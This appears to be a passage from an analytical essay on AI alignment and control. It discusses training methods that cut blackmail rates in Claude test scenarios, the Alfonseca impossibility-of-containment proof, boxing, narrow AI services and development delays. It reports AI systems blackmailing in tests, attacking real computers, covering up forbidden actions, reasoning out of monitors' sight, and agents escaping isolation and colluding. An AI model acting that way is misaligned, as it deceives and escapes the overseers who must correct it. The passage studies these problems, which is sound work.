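They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this material.

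In a less direct method, Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations had the same effect as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that the AI faced itself. The quality of the advice was crucial. As a last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

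They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, and Kutasov and colleagues think this gap caused the original problem. They think that when the model had to act by itself in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction about dangerous machines. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, which fits this explanation.

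These experiments are good evidence that training can change how a model behaves in situations unlike those it trained on. However, training directly on the dilemmas improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who relied on that method would have hidden the problem without fixing much of it.

Anthropic has used the better methods on every model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail tests. But a model that never fails in 1,000 independent trials could still have a failure rate as high as about 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar situations. This calculation assumes that real situations resemble the tests.

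Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues claimed to have fixed only one family of faults. They said their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

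Lindsey also described a problem with monitoring. Developers can often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

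Tests that models recognise can still be useful for comparing models, at least on how often they respect warnings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often reasoned about what a test was checking for. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it thinks it is being tested. The models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The same may not be true of a model with something to hide.

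In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. After the incidents of 2026, that view of current models looks a little generous, but the worry about future ones still seems right, because nobody has tested alignment methods on a system that could expect to win a conflict with people. Alignment partly works on present systems and might or might not work on the ones the argument is about.

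### A proof about every possible program

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) offered a mathematical proof that containing a superintelligence is impossible. They started from the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a computer program will finish or run forever on a given input. In the 1930s, Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program and every input.

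The new proof shows that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes, and never does if T runs forever.
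4. Harm could therefore tell us whether T finishes, for any T and I. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a program when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. Since that requires a procedure like Harm, they conclude that containment is impossible too.

The proof is valid, but it only rules out a procedure that works on *every* program. It doesn't rule out checking a particular one. For example, a program that adds ten numbers, prints the total and stops is plainly harmless. Yampolskiy, who is very pessimistic about control, also notes this limit.

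The paper's own example of busy beavers illustrates the difference. A *busy beaver* is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple computer. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016, about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved, and Alfonseca and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard it would be to inspect a superintelligence. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. But a six-state program was already known to run for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before stopping. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on checking whatever program they happen to get, since it is much easier to write a program so that people can check it.

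The definition of containment is also stricter than safety requires, because it forbids false alarms. A cautious inspector could block every program that nobody had shown to be safe. This would stop some harmless programs, so it wouldn't count as containment in the paper's sense, but it would still protect people. Drug regulators likewise can't judge every possible molecule, so they refuse any drug whose maker hasn't produced good evidence.

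Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. Engineers can prove that a program behaves correctly, which is called *formal verification*, but only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the whole world as its input. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence restricted enough to verify couldn't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

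People can prove useful things about a system without being able to predict everything it does. For example, a chess player can't predict a strong engine's next move but can be sure it will be legal. Similarly, if an AI controls an insulin pump, a few lines of ordinary code between the AI and the pump can refuse any dose above a safe maximum, and an engineer can prove that those lines work without understanding the AI.

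Extending this to a superintelligence would be extremely hard, for reasons that have little to do with the halting problem. "Never harm people" is much harder to state exactly than "never give more than ten units", and even the pump could do harm by giving too *little* insulin. Developers also can't design each part of a modern AI model to be easy to check, because its workings come from training. At present, they mostly have to rely on experiments instead of proofs.

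The proof also doesn't depend on intelligence. It applies equally to the software on a phone, and Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use phones every day without any formal guarantee that an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this practical kind of safety would extend to a superintelligence, and say that computability theory can't answer that question. They may be right, but their doubt then doesn't rest on the proof, so the proof adds little to the argument about alignment.

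### Yampolskiy's wider case

Without relying on that proof, Yampolskiy concludes from arguments and evidence in many fields that people can't fully control advanced AI. He also points out that nobody has shown that they can.

Part of his case concerns *boxing*, or keeping an AI in an isolated environment. He reports a general consensus among researchers that confinement can't succeed for long. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless", since an AI that can't send out information can't answer questions. If it can answer them, it can influence whoever reads the answers. The OpenAI agents' escape from isolation in July 2026 supports his view that confinement fails in practice.

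A box, however, has to be very strong only if the system inside is trying to get out. Alignment is meant to remove its reason to try, so evidence against boxing isn't evidence against alignment. In practice a developer would use both, because a weak box might be enough for a system with only small faults.

Yampolskiy also argues that people can't reliably predict, explain or verify the decisions of something more intelligent than they are. The reply to Alfonseca and colleagues applies here too, since people who can't predict every decision can still be confident about a few important ones, such as whether the system will accept a command to stop. People also don't "fully" control aircraft, reactors or their own children, and premise 4 is about whether they can reliably direct and correct AI, which is less demanding than full control.

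Yampolskiy's case is harder to answer in the long run. Suppose people have a 99 per cent chance of keeping control of advanced AI each year, and any loss is permanent. The chance of still being in control after a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. That reliability would be impressive for a new technology, but it isn't good enough if it never improves. If the yearly risk instead halved every ten years, the chance of never losing control would be about 82 per cent. Alignment has to keep getting better as the systems do, and Yampolskiy is right that nobody has shown it will. That is a good reason not to build a superintelligence yet, but it doesn't prove that nobody could ever control one.

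### Many services instead of one agent

Another possibility is to get the benefits of superintelligence without building a single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services, each of which would do a limited task with limited time and resources. To design a bridge, for example, one service might propose designs, another test their strength and a third estimate the cost, and a person would choose among the designs. Together the services might do anything a superintelligent agent could, but none of them would need long-term goals. Drexler thought services could also automate AI research, so that progress could be very fast without any machine redesigning itself.

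This would weaken the case for premise 4 because instrumental convergence applies to agents that pursue goals over time. A service that tests a bridge design and then stops has little use for more power. People could also compare the results of competing services, which would make it harder for any one service to mislead them.

It would be difficult to keep the services separate and limited. Competition would tempt firms to connect them and put an AI in charge, which would make the combined system an agent again. By 2026, developers had mostly taken the opposite approach to Drexler's, training one general model and giving it many different jobs, so even a modest service may have far more ability than its job requires. The July attack is a further warning, because supposedly separate agents worked together.

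If keeping AI in the form of narrow services required governments to ban general agents, this option would be a kind of restriction, and the services would be close to the tools that Aguirre wants to allow. Services are a separate option only if customers would choose them without a ban. Many customers would for medical diagnosis or protein research, but probably not for running a business. Services also don't prevent drift, because a firm could depend on a thousand narrow services that nobody understood as a whole.

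### Protection before danger

People might also change the order in which technologies arrive, an idea Bostrom named *differential technological development* in 2002. Society would speed up whatever protects against a dangerous technology and, where possible, slow down the dangerous technology itself, rather than try to stop it permanently.

Cybersecurity is the clearest recent example. In April 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #163* that Claude Mythos had found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave the model to cybersecurity companies before anyone else so that they could repair the world's most important software. Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*.

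Attackers and defenders can both use the ability to find weaknesses, so a head start is valuable to defenders. It is less valuable if they have to find every weakness. If they repaired 99.9 per cent of 18,000 weaknesses, 18 would remain, and an attacker might need only one. Still, each repair makes the attacker's search longer, and defenders with a better model can search again.

Cryptography shows the advantage of preparing protections in advance. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Newer standards, which researchers had developed to guard against quantum computers, weren't affected. The US government and the largest technology companies could therefore urge everyone to switch quickly, instead of having to invent a replacement.

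Protective technology helps less when a weakness can't be fixed. Nobody can make people immune to persuasion, and a superintelligence might attack in ways no one had prepared for. Against active loss of control, the most important protective technologies are probably alignment and better ways of monitoring AI. Differential development then means getting those to work before AI systems become too capable to correct, which raises the question of how much time is available.

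### Buying time

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to give itself more time to improve security and alignment. Mathur reported that it was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The delay will last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

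Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from AI is not fixed like a roll of the dice but depends on how carefully people build it, and that the right choices can make it very small. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but wants laws that slow development and prevent AI from improving itself without limit. His position is a counterexample to the three-way choice because it combines a mild restriction with a bet on alignment.

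In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to help them. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as the United States could go without losing.

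Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. If Lifland is right that alignment needs years, a domestic slowdown won't be enough, because a country with a one-year lead can't wait five years alone and stay ahead. If alignment needs only a few months more than developers would otherwise take, a domestic slowdown might be enough. The results on Claude don't show which is true, because they measure progress on present faults and not how much work remains.

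Restricting advanced AI could also give human enhancement the 25 years it needs. But ordinary researchers would have the same 25 years to work on alignment, so enhancement would matter only if they failed to solve it by then. Enhancement therefore makes more sense as a backup during a long restriction than as a reason to impose one.

Living alongside AIs under a shared legal system depends on alignment in a different way. Courts and police would soon need AI to investigate AIs that were faster and more capable than any human officer. These AI investigators needn't be perfect or superintelligent, but people would have to be able to trust them not to side with the suspects. Enforcing a restriction may eventually require trustworthy AI too, if inspectors have to work out which of billions of AI tasks are forbidden research.

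A strict limit on chips depends least on alignment, because people can count chips and inspect data centres themselves. So if alignment turned out to be impossible, legal coexistence and merging with machines would probably fail too, leaving restriction as the main way for people to stay in control.
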